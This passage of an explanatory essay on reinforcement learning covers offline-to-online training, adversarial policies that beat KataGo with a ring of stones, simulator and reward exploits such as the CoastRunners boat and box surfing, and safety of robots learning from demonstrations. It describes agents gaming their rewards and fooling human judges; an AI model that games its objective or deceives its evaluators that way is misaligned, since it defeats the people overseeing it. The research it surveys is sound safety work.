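Designers often train an agent offline before training it online, where it can test its value estimates. Performance may drop when online training begins. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces failures at this stage to diverging value estimates, with errors on the old data growing rapidly. It also finds that the best remedy depends on how well the pretrained policy performs compared with the dataset, since some agents need more stability and others need to change more easily.

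*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how long the drop lasts for a method called HiP3. Half of the 24 runs recovered within about 12,000 steps, and all of them did within 38,000. For a car that acts ten times a second, those recovery times would be about 20 minutes and just over an hour. For HiP3 and two other methods, the drop on one simulated robot dataset was five to eight times as large when the online task was new. Such a drop is tolerable in a simulator but not on a public road. The paper suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback or delaying large updates.

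Other remedies prepare the networks for online fine-tuning. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a new value network and trains it before fine-tuning begins, because an untrained one would disrupt the policy. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the policy network, which can become hard to change after long offline training. Its method copies the policy's behaviour into a new network. Using a new network without copying the behaviour worked better overall than ordinary fine-tuning but worse than the full method.

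Whether an agent stays close to the original behaviour depends on what it uses as its reference. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that no longer have their offline dataset during online training. If such an agent keeps cloning, it clones its own recent actions, and the original behaviour quickly disappears. Its actions also become less varied, so it discovers less. Freezing the model of the original behaviour prevented this and substantially improved results in seven sets of tasks. Diplodocus used a fixed clone of human behaviour as its reference for much the same reason.

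The caution that comes from pessimism is harder to keep once an agent trains on its own experience, because every action it tries becomes part of the data. A penalty of 1/√n falls from 1 after the first attempt to 0.1 after the hundredth. If the reward is right, the agent can learn from a few simulated crashes that the 30-degree turn is a bad idea. But the hopper with the negated reward stayed upright only because falling would have taken it outside its data. If it trained online with that reward, it would presumably learn to fall as soon as it could, because falling ends the episode and stops the negative rewards.

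## Which agents are easier for an adversary to exploit?

A correct reward doesn't protect an agent from an opponent who looks for its weaknesses. In Go, where the reward is simply winning, people have learned to beat programs that are normally far stronger than any professional. Most of those programs trained by self-play, but networks trained only on human games have the same weakness. Clones of human Diplomacy players are also easy to exploit.

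### Rock, paper, scissors

Suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. A win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0.

| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Paper | 40% | 30% | 0.1 |
| Scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

Paper is the *best response*, the reply that does most damage to this particular player. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measure a policy's weakness in a two-player zero-sum game as

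value of the game − policy's average result against its best response

and average this over the two sides. The value of the game is what a player gets when both sides play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors it is 0, so this player's exploitability is 0 − (−0.1) = 0.1. A player who chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0, because every reply wins as often as it loses. As in the earlier argument about Go, no opponent can push an exact equilibrium strategy below the value of the game.

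In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses all three moves equally often breaks even on average against one who favours rock, so a match between them wouldn't reveal the flaw. Always playing paper does reveal it, even though that strategy loses every game to scissors. An adversary can therefore beat a strong player without playing well in general.

Self-play can miss such flaws. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that learns only to beat its previous version will cycle endlessly from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. An idealised method called *fictitious play* avoids this by responding to the average of all earlier versions, which approaches playing each move a third of the time. But Go has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ decision points, according to Timbers and colleagues, so a network can train on only a tiny fraction of them and has to generalise to the rest.

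Nobody can compute a best response in games as large as Go and chess, so researchers freeze the agent and train an adversary against it. Timbers and colleagues did this with programs for both games that they had trained by self-play. In Go, the adversary learned to win however much search the program used in their tests, mainly by exploiting how computers score unfinished positions. In chess, it beat an early version of the program but none of the later ones. Timbers and colleagues suspect that it never won a game against the later versions and so had no reward to learn from. An adversary may therefore fail even when the agent is exploitable.

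Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a flaw is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a chess program that loses to one brilliant line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. It therefore helps to know how much training the adversary needed. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) add a human standard, under which a program should not make game-losing mistakes that a person of ordinary skill would avoid.

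All this assumes that the players have opposite interests. According to *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), even the best policy may be exploitable in cooperative settings such as driving. For example, the car at the junction may be right to brake even though pushy drivers can take advantage of it.

### Winning by falling over

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated humanoid robots that had learned simple sports by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversary could only move its own body, whereas earlier attacks on such agents altered the pixels or other data they receive, which a real opponent usually can't do.

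The adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's training, and won 86% of games as the blocker. It never stood up but collapsed into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner then fell over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues tested a runner that couldn't see where its opponent was.

| Blocker | Wins against a runner that sees it | Wins against a runner that can't |
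| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained by self-play | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | about 1% |

The blinded runner did worse against a normal blocker, as expected, but was almost completely protected from the adversary. This shows that the adversary was winning by influencing what the runner saw. Strange behavior alone wasn't enough, since a blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games.

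The attack's success varied with the opponent and the wrestlers' bodies. In sumo wrestling, where falling over means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One opponent fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the adversary did worse than an ordinary wrestler against two others. It also did much worse when both wrestlers had four-legged bodies with fewer joints, perhaps because it then controlled less of what its opponent saw.

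Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner against the adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against normal blockers, while one trained against both kept most of its skill. But new adversaries trained against the improved runners won at least as often as the first had, though they now had to trip the runner up, which is closer to normal blocking.

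None of these robots learned from human demonstrations, and Gleave and colleagues didn't try the same attack on a runner trained to imitate people. The robots were also not very good at their sports, so stronger agents might have been harder to exploit.

### A ring of stones

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested a much stronger agent in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained adversaries to beat KataGo, the best publicly available Go program at the time, which learns by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. Each adversary began with random weights and played an early version of KataGo, then stronger versions as it started to win. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

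The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search. It tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing too early. The adversary lost 1,000 out of 1,000 games after this change, so they trained another.

The second adversary used about 14% of KataGo's compute and found a more serious flaw. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it (the group's *liberties*). The adversary lets KataGo surround a small group with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before it loses the whole ring. A human amateur in KataGo's place could capture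 the small group first.

| Continuations KataGo searches per move | Adversary's wins |
| --- | --- |
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. Search clearly helps, but Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 continuations. At 10 million, it needs over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Although the adversary can beat KataGo, it plays so badly that amateurs beat it.

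People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. According to the project's page *Human games*, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in 14 games out of 15, and Leela Zero, another self-play program, in 6 out of 9. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

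### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against a flaw that people can describe in a sentence, and trained new adversaries against each defence.

KataGo's developer had already tried one of these defenses. Starting in December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, began from positions with a ring on the board. This worked well against the original adversary.

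For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. When KataGo was training, it played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

KataGo uses a *convolutional* network, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced it with a *transformer*, which can relate distant points directly, and trained a new program from scratch by self-play. On their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, they rate the program just short of superhuman.

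The table shows how well new adversaries did. The last column compares the total compute used for an adversary, including the compute for any earlier version it started from, with the compute used for the program it attacked.

| Defence | Continuations searched per move | Adversary's wins | Adversary's relative compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
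| Ring positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Ring positions, to May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The adversary in the top row exploited a different flaw by setting up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones as if it could capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids that recapture. KataGo made this mistake even though it had trained with the rule and received an input marking forbidden moves. The other adversaries all used rings, but varied the size of the ring or the shape of the group inside it. These changes make little difference to a human defender.

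The arms race did make KataGo harder to attack. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 continuations won only 4% at 4,096. But the hardened version lost 66% of its games against the original KataGo when both searched equally. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, which limited how many KataGo could train against.

The transformer's adversary seems to have taken a lot of compute, given that it started from the one trained against KataGo. Adapting it took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer. Without adaptation, the old adversary won 2.5% of games at 512 continuations, even though it loses to amateurs.

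### Why KataGo misjudges rings

David Wu, who created KataGo, blames a combination of network design and missing experience. A convolutional network has to pass information about liberties from stone to stone. Along a line of stones, each stone can add its own liberties to the count it receives and pass on the total. On a ring, the count can travel round and include the same liberties again. If a ring has eight liberties and the count goes round twice, the network gets a total of sixteen and overestimates how long the ring can survive.

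Wu's experiments support this. When he edited a position to break the ring but left everything else that mattered the same, the mistake usually disappeared. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, RobertJasiek asked how anyone could know this without reverse-engineering the network. Wu agreed that he had not proved it, but put his confidence in the general explanation at over 70%.

A network could learn to count correctly, but training rewards it little for doing so. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so losing every such game would lower KataGo's overall win rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. When ring positions appeared in a few tenths of a percent of its training games, KataGo's evaluations of many of them improved dramatically within two months.

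Tseng and colleagues attribute the flaw more to self-play, since the transformer shares it. In self-play, both players have the same blind spot. If both evaluate a vulnerable ring as safe, neither tries to capture it, and the network gets few examples that would correct the error. An outside opponent can break this pattern by attacking the ring, as Pelrine did.

These explanations are more compatible than they sometimes seem in the debate. Self-play and ordinary human play both produce few rings, and some networks need more examples than others to learn to handle them. But rarity alone doesn't explain why so much practice with rings protected KataGo from so few new kinds of ring. The network seems to have learned many separate cases instead of a general rule.

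### Would human games have helped?

The flaw appears in programs from several developers. Wu found that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo misjudged ring positions, and he thinks MiniGo did too. These programs follow the AlphaZero recipe, which succeeded AlphaGo Zero's and also uses no human games. Wang and colleagues report that people have also beaten Sai and FineArt with rings.

FineArt, built by the Chinese company Tencent, seems to be the exception, but we can't tell from it whether a warm start from human games leaves the flaw in place. China Daily (2017) reported that it had studied expert games before playing against itself, and had also learned from games against people. A Tencent vice-president told Synced (2017) that it had benefited from "the tutelage of world class Go players". But FineArt is closed-source, and Tencent may have trained the version that people beat years later quite differently.

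Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They trained two networks, one convolutional and one mixing convolutional and transformer layers, to imitate a million games between strong human players, without self-play. Both then played Wang's adversary 720 times, from 24 openings that already had a ring on the board.

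| Network trained on human games | Games lost to the adversary | Error in predicting who will own the stones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional | 70.4% | 2.58 |
| Mixed | 23.9% | 1.07 |

The error is the average squared difference between the predicted and true owner of each point, with White as −1 and Black as +1. A network that predicted 0, meaning undecided, for every point would score 1. The convolutional network was therefore confidently wrong about these rings, much like KataGo, and even the better network did no better than predicting 0 for every point.

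Human players know how to handle rings, but clones trained on their games didn't learn to, partly because relevant rings are rare. Wu estimates that a million games would contain fewer than a thousand. The recordings also contain only moves, not the reasoning behind them. An amateur asked to defend a ring would work out that the group inside can be captured first, but a clone learns that reasoning only if enough recorded moves depend on it. The recordings also don't include players trying to trick a computer.

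The experiment doesn't show whether training on human games makes the flaw better or worse, because Ju and colleagues didn't also train the same networks by self-play and test them in the same way. Their 70.4% can't be compared with KataGo's 97.3%, since their games started with the ring already in place and the adversary had never trained against their networks. An adversary trained to beat those networks would presumably win more often.

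No controlled test has settled the question. Such a test would require training one network design four ways (by cloning, by self-play from scratch, from a warm start, and with an anchor), then training adversaries with equal resources against each version. An anchor made from a clone like Ju's might not help much with rings, since it would pull the agent towards moves that are wrong there, but it might still keep the agent away from other strange positions. So far, the Go results show that self-play can leave serious flaws in a superhuman agent, and that switching to human recordings doesn't automatically remove them.

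### Exploiting clones

Gray and colleagues trained a Diplomacy agent to exploit six frozen copies of a policy cloned from human games (*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, 2020). The agent scored at least 54%, compared with an average share of 14.3%. A simpler program that looked only for the best reply to the clones on the current turn scored 69%.

SearchBot, which adds a one-turn search to the clone, was too slow to train an opponent against, so Gray and colleagues cloned SearchBot's games and trained an opponent against that copy. The opponent scored at least 42%, but they expect the real SearchBot to be much harder to exploit. The program that scored 69% against the plain clones scored only 11% against six SearchBots, which is less than an average share.

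Two experts, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, also looked for weaknesses in the agents. They played 35 games against six copies of each agent.

| Six copies of | Experts' average score |
| --- | --- |
| DipNet, an earlier clone | 39.1% |
| The improved clone | 22.5% |
| SearchBot | 5.7% |

The two experts played the agents in this order, with SearchBot last, so practice should have helped them most against it. Better cloning and search each lowered their score by about 17 points, but only search brought it below an average share. However, two experts playing 35 games could easily have missed weaknesses that a trained adversary would find.

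DORA, which learned without human games, was also exploitable. It lost roughly 86% of games against a trained opponent, but that figure can't be compared with the 54% here because DORA's games had two players, while the 54% comes from a seven-player game in which six copies of the clone all made the same mistakes at once.

Evidence from image classifiers also applies indirectly to robots that learn from camera images. Classifiers usually learn from labels supplied by people, with no self-play, and Wang and colleagues note that even the best remain vulnerable to images altered to fool them. Gleave and colleagues cite similar attacks on agents trained by reinforcement learning. A robot that copies human demonstrations typically processes its camera images with similar networks, so it probably shares this weakness, and learning from people would do little to protect it from a sticker designed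 to confuse it.

### Training opponents to find flaws

To expose weaknesses during AlphaStar's training, Vinyals and colleagues trained *exploiter* agents solely to beat the main agents, the ones they wanted to improve. When an exploiter found a weakness, the main agents faced the same attack in later training games, which created pressure to correct it. Ordinary self-play creates this pressure only if the agent happens to discover its own weaknesses.

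AlphaStar also relied on human games throughout its training, so we can't tell from its success how much the exploiters contributed. Wang and colleagues suggest that training against a varied population of this kind may be more robust than self-play, though it takes more compute. They also point to methods that approximate an equilibrium more directly. One has beaten professional poker players, and another has scaled to the board game Stratego, whose tree of possible games is far larger than Go's. If such methods removed the ring flaw, they would do so without human data.

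Human data may be more useful for finding flaws than for preventing them. AlphaStar's exploiters started from a clone of human players, and the opponent that Gray and colleagues trained started from the same clone it was attacking, so they could all play reasonably well from the outset and look for improvements. The chess adversary that Timbers and colleagues trained began at random and apparently never won a game it could learn from. Starting from human play would help both testers and attackers find flaws.

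## What happens when the simulator is wrong?

Agents that train in a simulator can exploit its flaws, much as the Go adversaries exploited KataGo's. The reward may leave out something people care about, or the physics may differ from the real world's. A bad reward would mislead a robot wherever it trained, but a trick that depends on inaccurate physics stops working, or does damage, once the robot leaves the simulator.

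### Rewards that leave something out

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI researchers used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant a good race. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

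*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), an earlier collection, covers evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy and vary the highest-scoring candidates. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks and scored them on their average speed over the ground in a ten-second life. He hoped they would walk, but they grew tall and rigid and fell over. Peter Krcah later scored creatures on how high their centre of gravity rose, and some became motionless towers. When he instead scored the height reached by the block that had started lowest, some grew into top-heavy poles that toppled head first and swung their feet into the air.

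Human judges can be fooled too. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to look as if it was grasping the object by hovering between the object and the camera.

A poorly designed score can be exploited on real hardware too. Bird and Layzell evolved a physical circuit that was supposed to generate a steady wave. Instead, it became a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers, and those signals looked steady enough over the two milliseconds the test measured.

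### Physics that gives something for nothing

Sims's swimming creatures found a different kind of loophole. By twitching small body parts, they reached speeds that would be impossible in real water. The simulator used Euler's method, which treats speed and force as constant during each short time step. For a limb that swings like a spring, each step multiplies its energy by

1 + (ω × h)²

where h is the length of the step and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. Suppose each step lasts 0.01 seconds. A slow limb with ω = 1 gains about 10% in energy over ten seconds. One that swings ten times as fast gains 1% at every step, so its energy grows about 21,000-fold.

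Lehman and colleagues also describe a program that Robert Feldt evolved in 1997 to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The program applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot and gave a perfect score to a program that would have been among the most dangerous candidates on a real carrier.

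In the best-known example from reinforcement learning, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek by self-play, with no human data (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). Hiders earned +1 at each step if the seekers could see none of them and −1 otherwise, and seekers earned the opposite. Both teams could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place.

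| Training games, approximately | New strategy |
| --- | --- |
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb in |
| 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps far from the shelter |
| 380 million | Seekers "surf" to the shelter on top of a box |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes first |

Surfing worked because agents could push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. If a seeker stood on a box, held it and pushed itself along, the box moved too. In reality, a person standing on a sledge can't move it by pulling on it.

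Baker and colleagues had expected locked ramps to be the last stage. Surfing appeared some 270 million games later, so anyone who stopped testing once hiders locked the ramps would have missed it. Dharna and colleagues report two more exploits from the same project. Before the play area had boundaries, hiders grabbed a wall and ran away forever behind it. Later, the hiders learned to remove ramps by pushing them through the boundary wall at just the right angle.

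These are selected examples, and Lehman and colleagues chose theirs from 90 submissions, so they don't show how often exploits occur. But OpenAI says in its account of the hide-and-seek work that agents "quite often" exploit an environment or its physics in unintended ways.

### Training inside a learned simulator

A simulator can be a neural network trained to predict what happens next. Ha and Schmidhuber built one for the video game *Doom* in 2018 and trained an agent inside it to dodge fireballs. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, or made fireballs fade as they formed. As with the untried steering angle in offline reinforcement learning, training favoured situations where the network was wrong. *Physical AI* warns of the same problem for robots that train in learned models.

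In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the learned game more random, so the agent couldn't rely on a precise trick. With very little randomness, the agent scored 2,086 in the learned game but 193 in the real one, about the same as random play. With more randomness, it scored 918 in the learned game and 1,092 in the real one.

### Randomising the simulator

Robots face a similar *transfer gap*, the loss of performance when a policy moves from simulation to hardware. Real floors may be more slippery than simulated ones, and real motors may be weaker or slower to respond. *Domain randomisation* varies such properties during training, so the policy has to cope with the whole range.

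Suppose a walking robot goes faster the harder its feet push, but slips if the push exceeds the floor's grip. If it trains only on a floor with a grip of 0.8, it will learn to push almost that hard and will slip on a real floor with a grip of 0.6. Now suppose the simulator draws the grip evenly from 0.4 to 1.0. A push of p earns p if it holds and nothing if the robot slips, so the average reward for pushes in that range is

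p × (1 − p) / 0.6

The expected reward is highest at a push of p = 0.5, where the robot still slips on one floor in six. If the reward function also deducts 1 point for each slip, the best push falls to 0.4 and the robot never slips. Randomisation therefore makes a robot only as careful as it needs to be to maximise its reward.

In *RMA* (2021), Ashish Kumar, Zipeng Fu and colleagues trained a four-legged robot in simulation, without recorded movements, while varying friction, loads, motor strength and terrain. A second network learned to estimate the current conditions from the robot's recent motion, so that the robot could adapt instead of always being cautious. The real robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass without failing in any trial. It succeeded in 70% of trials going down steps on a hiking trail and 80% on piles of cement and pebbles, although it had never trained on stairs or sinking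 ground.

Randomisation protects only against differences in features that the designers think to vary. Baker and colleagues randomised the rooms and objects in their hide-and-seek games, but agents could push themselves along without touching the ground in every version, so surfing always worked.

### Adding human motion to the reward

A robot whose training transfers well from simulation may still move strangely. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid that glided along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. The algorithm was searching for varied ways to move, not only fast ones. It found this easy alternative to walking after researchers removed a rule that ended each run once the body dropped too low.

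Recordings of people moving can discourage such solutions. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) rewards a simulated character for following a recorded movement moment by moment:

imitation reward = 0.65 × pose + 0.10 × speed of joints + 0.15 × hands and feet + 0.10 × centre of mass

Each score runs from 0 to 1. The pose score is exp(−2 × the sum of the squared joint-angle differences in radians). If only one joint is off, by 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), the pose score is 0.61. If the other three scores are perfect, the total is 0.74. Designers can add a reward for a task, such as hitting a target. The character still has to learn the forces that produce the movement, because motion recordings contain positions but no motor commands.

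Following one recording closely leaves little room to adapt. *AMP: Adversarial Motion Priors* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a classifier to distinguish short snippets of recorded motion from snippets of the character's own. The classifier aims to give recorded motion a score D of 1 and the character's motion a score of −1. The character earns

style reward = max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²)

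which is 1 for a snippet that passes as recorded, 0.75 for one in the middle and 0 for one that the classifier confidently rejects. The character can combine and adapt recorded movements as long as each snippet looks natural.

This makes the hip glide less attractive but doesn't rule it out. If task and style have equal weight, a trick that adds more than 1 to the task reward at each step is worth using even if it earns no style reward. The classifier also scores only brief snippets, so it could reward a natural gait even as the robot walks into a person.

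### Safer or only more natural?

Motion data can help a policy use less energy and work on a real robot, as well as make its movements look better. Without such guidance, simulated robots often learn violent, jerky movements that real motors can't reproduce. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) trained a four-legged robot with a few seconds of motion recorded from a dog. The resulting policy used much less energy than one trained without a style reward, and it worked on the real robot. As the title suggests, though, designers can get some of the same benefits by writing more detailed rewards.

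*BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) reports that human motion data helped real humanoids do cartwheels, sprint and perform jumping spins. In *ASAP* (2025), He, Gao and colleagues trained a humanoid to follow human movements in simulation. They then recorded how the real robot's motion differed from the simulation, used this data to correct the simulator, and retrained the policy. This reduced tracking errors more than domain randomisation did.

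But those agile movements also overheated motors and damaged two of the robots. A person can land a jump that would strain a robot's joints, so copying the movement faithfully may make the robot less safe. Neither athletic feats nor a natural gait shows that a humanoid is safe around people, and tracking error doesn't measure how often it falls or how hard it would hit someone. Motion data helps most when the recorded movement is gentle and suits the robot's body.

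### Improving a cloned robot

In manipulation, where robots handle objects, designers often start with human demonstrations and add reinforcement learning later. People record the demonstrations by controlling the robot remotely. Designers then typically train a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, to imitate them.

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model from the company Physical Intelligence. After cloning, the robot attempts a task and people label each attempt as a success or failure. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and uses these predictions to mark each action as better or worse than a threshold. Actions from human corrections are always marked as better. The policy then trains on both better and worse actions, with the mark as an extra input.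 In use, the policy always receives the "better" mark.

On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice on the robot more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no new demonstrations or corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues restarted each round from the original pretrained model because this helped prevent drift.

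In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), also at Physical Intelligence, freeze the large model and train a small network to adjust its movements. As in TD3+BC, training penalises the small network's movements by their squared distance from the clone's. The method used 15 minutes to five hours of robot practice per task and raised success on the hardest part of a screw-fitting task from 20% to 65%. In a test with an Ethernet plug, removing the penalty reduced performance more than removing any other part of the method.

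Cloning can also leave too little for reinforcement learning to work with. If an action never appears in the demonstrations, a simple clone gives it a probability of zero, so practice never tests it. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, prove that with too few demonstrations of certain tasks, there is at least an even chance that no amount of practice with the clone will fix this. Their remedy allows for uncertainty about what the demonstrator might do. In the simplest case, it mixes the clone with a policy that gives each action a probability of

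(times recorded + 1) / (all recordings in that situation + number of possible actions)

In the parked van example, the 5-degree, 10-degree and 30-degree turns would have probabilities of 81/103, 21/103 and 1/103. The extra variety shrinks as recordings accumulate, but it makes the turn that hits the wall possible again. For real robots, Wagenmaker and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by training many networks on resampled demonstrations and measuring how much their outputs differ. They then add more noise to the training actions where the outputs differ more.

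Researchers recorded ten demonstrations of a robot arm putting a toy corn cob in a pot. After 100 practice attempts per task, the robot used value estimates to choose among several movements generated by the policy. The table shows successes out of 20 trials.

| Task | Starting policy | Before practice | After practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corn in pot | Ordinary clone | 3 | 5 |
| Corn in pot | Posterior cloning | 7 | 13 |
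| Pick up banana | Ordinary clone | 2 | 10 |
| Pick up banana | Posterior cloning | 4 | 16 |

Twenty trials leave wide margins of error, but tests on 16 simulated tasks gave results in the same direction. In those tests, practice raised the ordinary clone's success rate from 22% to 36% and the posterior clone's from 24% to 63%.

The benefit may not require riskier practice. In one simulated lifting task, Wagenmaker and colleagues used the ordinary clone for practice and the posterior clone only to propose movements afterwards. This succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 81% when they used the posterior clone for both.

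### Practising on real hardware

Unlike a simulated robot, a real one can break things while it learns. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a policy starting from scratch can damage hardware long before it becomes useful. Their method allows only policies within a set distance of a policy cloned from demonstrations, then uses human comparisons between pairs of runs to choose among them. With four times as many demonstrations, the allowed distance roughly halves.

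Macuglia and colleagues use the *Hellinger distance*, which compares the probabilities of whole runs under two policies on a scale from 0 to 1. If the demonstrators never break anything, a policy at a distance of 0.1 from them can break something in at most about 2% of runs, and one at 0.05 in at most 0.5%. In practice, the method limits the distance from a policy cloned from the demonstrations, not from the demonstrators. It was tested only in simulation, so they didn't measure how much damage it would prevent on real robots.

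The clone can reduce failures during training even when it doesn't improve the final result. In the Ethernet test, Xu and colleagues trained the small network without showing it the large model's proposed movement, but kept the pull. The network eventually performed as well but failed more often during training, which a comparison of finished robots would not have shown.

People also provide much of the protection. Xu and colleagues let an operator take over during practice and decide when the learning policy gets control. Amin and colleagues use people to reset the scene, label the results and correct serious mistakes. They describe their exploration as largely greedy, meaning the robot mostly does what already seems best, and new solutions come from chance variation or human help. It is therefore hard to tell from these results how safe the same robots would be if they practised alone.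 *Physical AI* recommends reporting human interventions and safety incidents alongside success rates, which would make their safety easier to judge.

Robots can learn movements that nobody demonstrated, even when training pulls them towards the cloned policy. In the Ethernet test, the cloned policy often touched the port, backed away and tried again. After practice, the robot usually inserted the plug in one smooth motion. If it missed, it pressed and wiggled the plug, which never happened in the demonstrations. Half of its insertions were faster than every human demonstration.

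### Could demonstrations have stopped the box surfers?

Wiggling the plug was useful, but it shows that a robot can still discover new behaviour despite a pull towards human behaviour. In a faulty simulator, that new behaviour could just as easily be a way of exploiting the simulator's errors.

Demonstrations can make an exploit harder to find. If ordinary self-play would find a trick once in ten million games, it would probably find it many times in 380 million. If anchoring the policy to human play made the trick a thousand times rarer, the chance of finding it at all in those 380 million games would be about 4%. But human skill can also speed up the search. The seekers learned to surf only after they had learned to use ramps, and a policy cloned from human players might start with that skill.

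A KL penalty might not stop a seeker that had already found the trick. Box surfing uses ordinary actions, such as grabbing and moving, in an odd situation. Suppose a clone would grab the box under its feet 1% of the time and then have a 10% chance of making each of 20 pushes. A seeker that always did this would diverge from the clone by ln 100 + 20 × ln 10, or about 51 nats. If surfing lets the seeker see a hider for 50 more steps, it gains 100 points, because each of those steps earns +1 instead of −1. The seeker therefore still benefits from the exploit unless the penalty's weight is above about 2. A penalty that strong would also discourage any legitimate strategy that was equally unusual and earned no more.

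Banning every unrecorded action would be stricter, but it wouldn't stop an exploit built from recorded ones. It would also have kept the robot from learning to wiggle the plug. And if the demonstrators recorded their play in the faulty simulator, they might have found the trick and passed it on to the clone.

Testing the finished policy in a second simulator, as He and colleagues did with their humanoid, could expose a seeker that depends on surfing, if the second simulator doesn't share the flaw. It wouldn't expose the racing boat, which would keep circling the lagoon in any simulator where the score rewarded it.

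## Which agents can people predict?

People can correctly predict how well an agent will perform without foreseeing the method it will use. The researchers who built the hide-and-seek game could expect the seekers to get better at finding hiders, but they didn't foresee that the seekers would do it by surfing on boxes.

### What there is to predict

If a chess engine is rated 800 Elo points above its amateur opponent, its expected score is 99%, so a spectator who knows only the ratings can forecast the result. The engine's next move is much harder to forecast. A spectator who could predict every move could play as well as the engine by making those moves. Anyone weaker than an agent must therefore fail to predict some of its actions, however the agent learned to play.

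For safety, knowing how an agent will fail often matters more than knowing that it will usually succeed. KataGo's users could predict that it would beat them, but for years nobody predicted that it could be beaten by a strategy involving a ring of stones. It also matters whether a second training run would produce an agent with the same habits. If it wouldn't, a year of experience with one version of a driving agent may be a poor guide to the next, even if only the random starting weights change.

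### Matching human moves in chess

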